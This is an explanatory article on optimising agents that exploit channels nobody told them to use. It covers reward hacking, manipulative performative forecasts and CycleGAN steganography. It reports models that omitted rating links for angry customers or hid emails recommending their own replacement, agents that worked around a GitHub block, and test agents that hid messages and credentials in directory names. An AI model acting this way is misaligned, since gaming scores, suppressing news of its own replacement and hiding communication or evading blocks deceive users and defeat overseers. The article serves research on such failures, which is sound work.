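# Optimising agents that exploit communication channels they were not told to use

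## What it means to use a channel unasked

An optimising agent is a system that selects its actions to raise a number. Examples are a recommender that picks the posts most likely to draw clicks, a trading program that seeks profit, and a language model whose developers train or instruct it to pass a test. The number rarely captures everything the designers care about, and it usually puts few limits on how the agent may raise it. The agent can raise it in some ways by acting through people, other machines or stored records, including ones the designers never considered. AI safety researchers treat the use of such routes as part of a wider problem called specification gaming or reward hacking.

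Suppose a trading agent holds 1,000 shares priced at $10 each, and its score is the market value of the portfolio at the end of the week. It can either spend the week on better research, which adds $200 in expectation, or post a rumour about the company on a public forum. Nobody has asked it to post anything or told it not to. The rumour has a 50% chance of raising the share price by 10%, which would add $1,000, and otherwise leaves the price unchanged. Posting it therefore adds $500 in expectation, $300 more than the research.

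The result does not depend on finely tuned numbers, since posting the rumour scores higher whenever it works more than one time in five. The score does not include either the losses of people who buy at the inflated price or whether the rumour is true. A designer could fix this case by charging the agent more than $300 for each false post, but would do so only if they had already considered that the agent might post.

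If posting raises the agent's expected score, the agent has a reason to post. Causal influence diagrams (graphs of an agent's decisions and what they affect) make this sense of "reason" precise. Whether a given agent ever finds the rumour, though, depends on how it learns.

### Objective, channel and specification gaming

In this example, the objective is the portfolio's value, the measured quantity that training or instructions push an agent to raise. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe an objective function as an expression of how well a model is achieving a goal that a person specified. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the objective is usually a reward to maximise. They distinguish the ideal specification, a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, from the design specification, the proxy the designer builds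 in. The trader's ideal specification might be "earn money by judging companies well, and mislead nobody". Its design specification is a single dollar figure, so a rumour that raises the figure satisfies the design specification but violates the ideal one.

A channel is any route by which information passes between an agent and people, other agents, other systems or its own later self. Chat windows, email accounts and shared folders are channels, and so is a trade large enough to move a price. A route can be a channel even if nobody built it to carry messages. Computer security has an older and narrower term, "covert channel", which Butler Lampson coined in 1973 for routes not intended for information transfer at all, such as a program's effect on how busy a machine is. Covert channels matter because they bypass a system's access controls. The forum in the example doesn't bypass any controls;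 nobody mentioned it.

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, who had collected around 60 examples, defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. In its first example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm collected the reward by turning the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top and was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one.

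In the original experiment, described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack bricks. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce a stack. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. The published version gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm off the table and 1 for completing the stack. The flip appeared while they were designing these rewards, when the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. In another failed version, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The finished controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.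 The learning method could therefore do the task, and the fault lay in the rewards the researchers had chosen, which Krakovna and colleagues also blame in such cases.

Flipping a brick passes no information to anyone, so it is specification gaming without a channel. A second case in the same post does involve a channel. A simulated hand was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched it on video. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The video was the channel through which they judged the work, and the hand's position changed what they saw.

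Overlooked channels are a special case of a general weakness in task design. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a road-traffic optimiser whose designers assume, without noticing, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. They expect most false assumptions to concern details that "simply never occurred to the designer", and they expect more of them as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. The assumption that the agent can affect the share price only by trading is of the same kind.

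Unasked use of a channel can also be what the designer would have wanted. A coding agent that consults a manual nobody mentioned has probably helped its user. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Nobody had anticipated either solution. In their post, they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Calling something specification gaming therefore involves a judgement about what the designer meant, and people can disagree about it.

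### Permitted, unmentioned and prohibited channels

A channel is permitted if the designers or users told the agent to use it, and prohibited if they told the agent not to use it or configured the agent's environment to block it. All other channels are unmentioned, and these are by far the largest category, because no instruction lists every channel an agent might use.

An agent that treated everything unmentioned as forbidden would be nearly useless. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects its models, when they act as agents, to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, calls for a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the assistant both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects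 are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. It can be a written record with fields for allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time. If the task does not fit inside the scope, the assistant should tell the user and seek approval.

The document gives an example of an unmentioned channel, in which a user wants advice about trouble with a peer. The assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative, however helpful that might seem. High-risk activities, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, are prohibited by default unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. Under these rules the invented trader could not post its rumour, since a false rumour is deception. A truthful and flattering post about the company would be a harder case. The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production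 models do not yet fully match it.

A technical block can also make it unclear whether an action is prohibited or merely unmentioned. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents trained by the team behind the Qwen language models. The team blocked certain actions involving the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The block did not literally cover those commands, but anyone who considers its purpose will call them prohibited.

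An agent can misuse a channel that it is allowed to use. The clearest tests of this are in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's eight settings, a language model works as a customer service agent and is told to end every conversation by giving the customer a link for rating its performance. Another model plays the customers, some friendly and some belligerent. The agent can get better ratings by leaving out the link when the customer is angry.

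The researchers measured how often each model omitted the link when customers were belligerent and subtracted how often it did so when they were friendly, counting any negative result as zero. A model that occasionally omits the link regardless of the customer's tone therefore scores close to zero.

In a second, similar setting, the model sorts a user's emails into "read" and "ignore". One email is from a colleague who recommends switching to a better email assistant. For comparison, an otherwise similar email recommends replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. If the model marks the first email "ignore" more often than the second, it is using the labels it was supposed to apply to keep news of its possible replacement from the user.

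Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the suite's settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models from Anthropic least often. The models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer systems, and the settings are artificial. Still, models from competing companies showed the same pattern.

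The researchers also tried prohibiting the misuse, by telling the models not to share the link selectively and giving equally specific warnings in the other settings. Gaming fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started low, but it did not disappear. They expect such warnings to work less well in real use, because a developer would have to know about an exploit in advance to prohibit it.

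### Outward, inward, sideways and forward

Channels also differ in where they lead and what an agent can gain from them. Four directions cover the cases:

- Outward, to influence people or markets. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) describes a simulated trader whose own orders move the prices that determine its profit.
- Inward, to obtain information. Rogero cites an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, in which a second model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had been looked up.
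- Sideways, to other agents. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's test agents wrote notes to one another in a shared software store, and later hid messages in the names of its directories.
- Forward, to the agent's own later self. A coding agent might save a password in a project file that its next session will open (an invented case).

Outward use raises a difficulty that the other directions mostly avoid, because the people an agent influences may be the people it is supposed to satisfy. Krakovna and colleagues find no clear distinction between satisfying a preference and shaping it. They imagine a navigation system that scores well when users reach the places they want to go. The system can raise its score by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

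An action that brings in information can also send it out. Opening a web page, for example, sends a request that can carry information to whoever runs the site. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user asks about a tax credit, and the assistant finds a page recommending a link with the user's social security number and income in the address. OpenAI counts opening that link as a violation, although the assistant would open it only to look something up.

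The sideways and forward cases also overlap. When one run of a model leaves a note and a later run of the same model reads it, the later run can be described as another agent or as the first agent's later self. Which description we use matters less than whether the note persists. In the incident at OpenAI, messages containing credentials, techniques and requests passed between separate runs. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* concludes from this that individually limited runs can build up a shared memory, which a safety analysis of any single run would miss.

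### Exploiting without malice or awareness

An agent exploits a channel when training, search or planning settles on a behaviour that uses the channel because that behaviour scores well. Rudner and Toner describe a parallel case in which a captive dolphin in Mississippi earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin began storing litter in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish than handing over whole items would have. An incentive and the animal's ability to learn are enough to explain this behaviour.

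In the trading simulation the optimiser is simpler still. Each candidate is a list of trades, called a gene in the study. The program runs each list in an artificial market, records the profit and searches for the list that earns the most. The trader's builder does not intend to manipulate the market, and a list of trades cannot intend anything, so if the search arrives at manipulation, it does so because manipulation is profitable.

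Language models are a harder case because they can write out their reasoning. Rogero contrasts early systems, which found high-scoring tricks "more or less by accident" and kept them because they scored well, with recent ones whose cheating looks planned. He cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These rationales are evidence that the models represent the trick in some way, but they are weaker evidence of bad intent, because a model that describes a shortcut as ordinary problem-solving may not be classifying it as cheating.

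Other results suggest that written deliberation is not necessary for gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned before acting. Overall, models gamed slightly more when they reasoned more, but the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning switched off.

Training had a larger effect. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed its objectives between 32% and 170% more often than the earlier version. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning it had instilled.

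An agent can do serious harm without malice. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) argues that a person may take a shortcut out of temptation, while an agent can select the same shortcut because it helps to raise the score. Writing about the OpenAI incident, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* adds that persistent pursuit of a narrow proxy can do severe harm without any broad hostile objective, provided the system can find capabilities and combine them. The harm therefore depends more on the agent's skill than on its motive. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted.

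## When an agent has a reason to use a channel, and when it learns to

Causal diagrams can show what reasons an agent would have to use a channel before anyone builds the system. Whether the agent will act on those reasons depends on further conditions, which vary with the learning method.

### A diagram of the rumour

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for its score, and every other node for some feature of the world. An arrow means that one thing can directly affect another, and the arrows never form a loop. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can observe before it chooses.

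The smallest useful diagram of the trader has one node of each kind:

post → share price → portfolio value

A fuller diagram would include the alternative, research, which also raises the portfolio's value by improving the choice of shares. It would also have an arrow from the post to the losses of people who buy at the inflated price, but no arrow from those losses to the portfolio.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Take an agent that follows its best policy. Now give one variable, X, the value it would have had if the agent had made some other choice d, and leave all the other effects of the actual choice in place. If this changes the expected score, and does so for every best policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

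E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the score and X_d is the value of X under choice d. Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observed before choosing.

With the numbers used earlier, the trader's best policy is to post, which gives its portfolio an expected value of $10,500. If the trader posted but the price took the value it would have had without the post, the portfolio would be worth $10,000. The two figures differ, so the trader has an incentive to control the price. If only the buyers' losses took the value they would have had without the post, the portfolio's expected value would still be $10,500. The losses are only a side effect of the best policy, and the trader has no reason to cause or avoid them.

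A trader can have an incentive to control the price even when posting is not its best choice. If the rumour worked only one time in ten, posting would add $100, so the trader would do better to spend the week on research, which adds $200. It would still have an incentive to move the price, because getting the effect of the post as well as the research would add another $100.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the objective, so one can check for these incentives by looking at the arrows. To see that the path is necessary, suppose it is missing. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X is the same whatever the agent does. If no path leads from X to the objective, the score is the same whatever happens to X. In both cases, the substitution in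 the definition has no effect. To prove the other direction, they show how to choose functions and probabilities for any diagram that has such a path so that the incentive exists.

Saying that the graph "admits" the incentive means that at least one model with that graph has it. Other models with the same graph may not, because the diagram contains no numbers. For example, the trader might post on a forum that nobody reads, or it might have bet equal amounts on a rise and a fall. Its rumours might also lower the price by 10% as often as they raise it by 10%, so that posting moves the price without changing its expected value. A path is therefore a reason to investigate further. If the diagram is correct, the absence of a path rules the incentive out.

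An agent may also benefit from controlling something it cannot influence, as the trader would from setting interest rates. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of control, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes a definition of it as the most that a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. The paper restricts control incentives to variables that the agent can influence, so that the incentives help to predict behaviour.

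Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that is scored on clicks. They represent a user's opinions with two nodes, one for before the user reads the recommended posts and one for after. The recommender would benefit from controlling both, but only the later opinions lie on a path from its decision to the clicks. It may therefore have an incentive to show posts that provoke strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably.

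Everitt and colleagues state that the criterion does not measure how strong an incentive is and that it handles causal relationships that change over time poorly. Above all, it requires the modeller to know the causal structure. They argue that this structure often follows from design choices, but that is least true of unmentioned channels. A designer who assumes that the trader's orders are too small to move the market, and who never thinks of the forum, will draw no arrow from the decision to the price. Under the criterion, the trader will then have no incentive to control the price.

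### From a present incentive to a pursued one

A correct diagram still leaves open what a learning system will do. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change their own future inputs, as a news recommender does when it changes its readers. They distinguish three stages:

- An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance.
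- It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

An agent has an incentive to use a channel only if the channel affects its score. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. It would have no such incentive if all users were equally predictable.

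The incentive is revealed only if the effect also returns within the period that the learner's score covers. In reinforcement learning, designers usually multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the trader's research pays $200 at once and its post pays $500 on average after k days. Posting then scores higher only if γ^k × 500 > 200, or γ^k > 0.4. With γ at 0.9, the post is worthwhile if the price responds within eight days. With γ at 0.5, the limit is one day, and with γ at 0, the price must respond immediately.

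A learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0 is myopic, so it has no reason to give up immediate reward for users who are easier to predict or a higher price later. Many systems that predict the next click are myopic, and an incentive to change users can exist but be hidden from them.

A second process outside the learner can reveal the incentive again. Krueger and colleagues use population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters some of their settings. Each learner may still optimise only its immediate result, but the outer process compares learners after their actions have had time to change the environment. It can therefore favour a learner whose earlier actions made its later task easier. In their experiments, adding this process was enough to make some myopic learners sacrifice immediate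 performance for later gains, even though the performance measure stayed the same.

Human decisions can have the same effect. Suppose a company trains several recommenders to predict the next click, runs each on a separate group of users for a month, and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. This selection favours recommenders that change users in ways that lead to more clicks, even though the training did not reward such changes. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only what a system should achieve, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify how it should do so.

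Things other than time can hide an incentive. A model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, and developers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training, which works only as long as the data stay out.

A learner may not pursue an incentive even after it is revealed. Working out which recommendations drive users away may be too hard. The learner may also gain more by changing individual users' interests or simply predicting better, just as research may work better than the rumour in the earlier example. Two training runs of the same algorithm can also settle on different behaviours by chance.

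This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If a recommender does not manipulate its users, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or it may only lack the capacity or training to exploit that incentive. In the second case, a larger model or a longer training run could change its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple test environments, in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

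They also warn that a hidden incentive is not a prohibition. A recommender with no incentive to change its users' preferences may still change them by accident. They often prefer this to an incentive to keep preferences fixed, which would give the system a reason to resist changes that people undergo for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

### Finding the channel by trial or by planning

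A learner that works by trial and error must perform a behaviour before the reward can reinforce it, so the behaviour has to be among its possible actions. A program that can only buy and sell will never post a rumour, however profitable the rumour would be. The behaviour must also occur often enough during exploration. The simulated arm, for example, did not finish a stack of bricks often enough.

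Even a learner that posts the rumour by chance may not recognise its value. The post brings either $1,000 or nothing with equal probability, so its payoff averages $500 with a standard deviation of $500. Suppose that research always pays $200. After one post, a learner has an even chance of concluding that posting is worthless. It needs about eleven posts before the average advantage of $300 over research is twice the standard error. A recommender can learn more easily, because every recommendation it makes is already a small trial of the channel to its users.

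An agent that plans can skip these trials if it has a model of how the world responds, because it can compare actions in the model before taking any of them. A language model trained on accounts of stock fraud could propose the rumour on its first day as a trader, and its training record would contain no earlier post for anyone to notice.

The clearest theoretical case of this is a forecaster that knows how people will react to its forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters that are scored for accuracy. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting its true beliefs. The usual proofs assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*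 (2025), John McCarthy stated that assumption explicitly in 1956, and most later work on scoring rules has kept it.

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

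The forecast is honest when f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster receives twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82 on average, so the average score is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

The highest-scoring forecast in the example is worse than either. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the actual probability rises to 94.6% and the expected score to 0.892. This forecast is inaccurate and disastrous for the bank, and a forecaster that knows f can find it by calculation alone. The channel is the newspaper's readers, whom the AI is permitted to inform and whose behaviour it changes by informing them.

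The honest forecast and the best-scoring one also differ for other functions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if f comes from a suitably smooth random distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one strictly between 0 and 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. These toy cases show that the effect can be substantial, but they do not estimate its size in real forecasting.

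Planning also complicates Krueger and colleagues' three stages, which they define by what a learner would pick up from training. A planner acts on what its model predicts, and the model can be wrong. If the model overestimates how often rumours work, the trader may post one when its real incentive is to do research, which would pay more. Trial and error would tend to correct that mistake, but a planner may make it on its first attempt.

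### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study the same feedback. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their framework, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

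PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula, so a model can lower its risk either by predicting the data better or by shifting the data towards cases that are easier to predict. A method that minimises the whole expression will use both.

Ordinary retraining does not minimise the whole expression. Engineers deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to those data and repeat. At each round they choose

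θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θₜ).

Engineers fit the new model to a fixed set of data produced by the old one, so fitting does not reward the new model for changing the data. If repeated refitting converges, it reaches a performatively stable point, where the model is already the best fit to the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the mark and ε is the effect of the prediction. In a simple case, μ and ε are both 0.2.

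Each round of retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus 0.2 times its previous value. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, converging to μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25. At that value, the model predicts heads with 75% probability for a coin marked +1, which matches the actual probability.

Minimising the performative risk directly gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. The model then predicts heads with a probability of 83.3%, while the actual probability is 76.7%. Its prediction is less accurate than before, but its average loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the added error increases it. Retraining from the stable point cannot find this improvement, because it holds the coins fixed, and any change to θ then increases the loss.

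Retraining does not always converge. If the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if any change in the parameters moves the data by less than γ/β times the size of that change. β measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum (this γ is unrelated to the discount on future rewards). They also prove, under similar conditions on the loss, that the stable and optimal points lie close together when the parameters influence the data only weakly.

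When the conditions fail, the gap between the stable point and the optimum can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable point does not account for the model's influence at all and can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the stable point as a good approximation to the optimum only under certain assumptions. Much of this literature aims to minimise loss, so it treats the gap as a problem. A designer who does not want the model to steer people can use the gap to measure how much steering would reduce the loss.

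A stable point can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly choosing a forecast, with the outcome probabilities held fixed during each choice, leads to honest forecasts. Which honest forecast the process reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a process that starts at 50% falls to 10%, while one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. The second forecaster is honest and never searched for a way to cause a bank run, but its forecasts help to cause one.

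### Telling directed influence from incidental influence

A system that seeks influence and one that merely has it can produce the same events. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They use this adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, which offers a way to tell the two systems apart. To apply the test to the trader, an experimenter would stop posts from affecting the price, let the trader learn about the change, and see whether it still posts.

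Their simplest example is a mouse that chooses between going left and right on ice. It slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not change size if someone widens the pipe.

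A further experiment can show whether an agent values something in itself or only as a means to something else. The experimenter breaks the link between the share price and the trader's score, then varies how strongly posts move the price. If the trader no longer responds to that variation, it valued the price only for its effect on the score.

The result depends on what gets a chance to adapt. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are fixed after training, so they behave the same way even if the world changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore usually count the policy and its training process together as the agent. An experimenter must retrain the system in the altered world, because watching a fixed policy keep posting shows little about why training produced the posting. People can adapt when someone tells them about the change. A language model may also adapt if it reads about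 the change in its instructions, in which case the experimenter does not need to retrain it.

The test also exposes mistakes in the path criterion. Everitt and colleagues suggested scoring a recommender on clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, so that no path would run through the user's changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that whether this works depends on how engineers obtained the model. If they fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its influence on people, although the diagram shows no such path. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Everitt and colleagues meant a different procedure, but the same diagram fits both.

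A related mistake can arise when a system has several parts. In actor-critic learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions that another (the critic) rates highly, and the critic learns to predict rewards. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent has no path through the state of the world to the critic's accuracy score, so it suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the world, even though the two components together learn to influence it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents, so the single-decision criterion does not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent shows the incentive.

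The procedure's guarantees assume that agents always choose the best response to each change and that the experimenter can make the necessary changes. Real learners do not always choose the best response. If a retrained trader keeps posting when posting no longer benefits it, it may be indifferent to the price, or it may not have trained for long enough to stop.

Systems that the investigator cannot change are the hardest to study. Kenton and colleagues assume access to experimental data and leave to future work the question of when observation alone would be enough. A researcher outside a social media company cannot retrain its recommender in a world where users' opinions have no effect on clicks. If the company changes the recommender's objective for its own reasons, the researcher can compare behaviour before and after, but users, content and other parts of the system may change at the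 same time.

Outsiders may also measure the wrong variables. In Kenton and colleagues' framework, what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the model includes. If an investigator can see the share price but not the trader's portfolio, the procedure will label the price as the trader's objective. The investigator would then fail to predict that the trader would stop caring about the price once it sold its shares.

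After an incident, investigators often have logs of a single occurrence. These may show that a trader posted, the price rose and the trader profited, but they would look the same for a program that posts cheerful messages about every company whose shares it owns and would continue even if nobody read them. If investigators have the model, they can run it in a copy of the environment where using the channel brings no benefit. If the model stops using the channel after learning of the change, that is good evidence of directed influence. If it continues, the cause could be habit, a failure to notice the change, or a difference between the copy and the original.

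## Early laboratory accidents: circuits and networks that found hidden signals

The classic cases involve learners that could not plan, such as a handful of transistors or a pair of networks that redraw images. In each case, a search guided only by a score found a solution that used information the researchers did not know was available.

### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers usually set that rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment.

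Layzell used a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination. A genetic algorithm generated switch settings, instruments measured the output of each resulting circuit, and the algorithm produced new settings from those that scored best. Each score came from a physical circuit rather than a simulation.

The target was 25 kHz. Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, which failed because transistors wired at random almost never oscillate. He then decided to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. (Popov and colleagues later added intermediate rewards to their brick-stacking task for the same reason.) For an output with amplitude a and average frequency f, the score was

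a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|).

f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over two milliseconds, so their ratio rewards a steady signal. The constant k converts frequency to volts and makes a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal worth 3. A circuit whose output was below 60 Hz scored only *a*. Layzell had anticipated one stray signal in the room, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, and set this limit so that the equipment would not mistake it for oscillation.

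Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. These signals stayed steady enough over two milliseconds to score well, and the formula treats received signals the same as generated ones. For example, a received signal that averaged 20 kHz and drifted between 19 and 21 kHz during sampling (invented figures) would get about 2.2 of the 3 points for frequency.

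A radio needs an aerial and a very high input resistance. The board's printed tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch supplied a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby, which confirmed the high resistance. Bird and Layzell do not report testing the source of the signals directly by moving the computers or switching them off, so the source remains an inference, though a well-supported one.

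Layzell's circuits used other parts of the laboratory too. Some earlier circuits worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, so they did not treat the radio as a failure. The only earlier device they knew of that had built its own sensor without "experimenter specified information channels" was an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide in advance how the environment can affect the circuit; causal influence diagrams have the same limitation.

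### The photograph hidden in the map

The radio circuits picked up a signal that was already in the room. In a later case, two networks trained together created their own signal.

CycleGAN learns to translate images from one style to another without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs.

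Their training has two goals. The first is realism: two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G do worse when their images look fake. The second is that an image should survive a round trip. The cycle-consistency loss measures how far it falls short:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The hope was that F would preserve information about the photograph in the visible content of the map, for instance by drawing a road where the photograph shows a road.

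Chu and colleagues noticed that G reconstructed photographs from maps too accurately. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G reproduced every dot in its original position. They found the same result with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

The loss rewards this because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so many photographs share one correct map. Two photographs might be identical except that a roof is white (brightness 1) in one and black (brightness 0) in the other. If F draws the same map for both, G must produce the same roof both times. Whatever that roof's brightness, the average error on it is at least 0.5.

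Suppose F brightens the roof on the map by 1/256, one step on the usual scale, whenever the real roof is white. G can learn to draw a white roof when the map has the extra brightness and a black one when it does not. The error falls to zero, and the discriminator has almost nothing new to detect.

Training can produce such a code gradually. If F's maps already vary slightly with the photographs, G reduces its error by amplifying any variation that correlates with a detail in them. F then reduces the loss further by making that variation more consistent. Chu and colleagues found evidence that G adapts this way. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph.

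The cycle-consistency loss rewards the networks for carrying the detail, and the discriminators penalise anything that makes the map look unrealistic. Together these favour a faint signal, even if the networks have no preference for secrecy.

Several tests showed that most of the information about the photograph was in a fine, faint pattern rather than in the visible map. Increasing the local contrast revealed patterns in parts of the map that looked blank. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction of the photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect.

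In another test, the researchers edited a tree into a photograph of a field, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the radio, because the researchers changed the signal themselves and got the result they expected.

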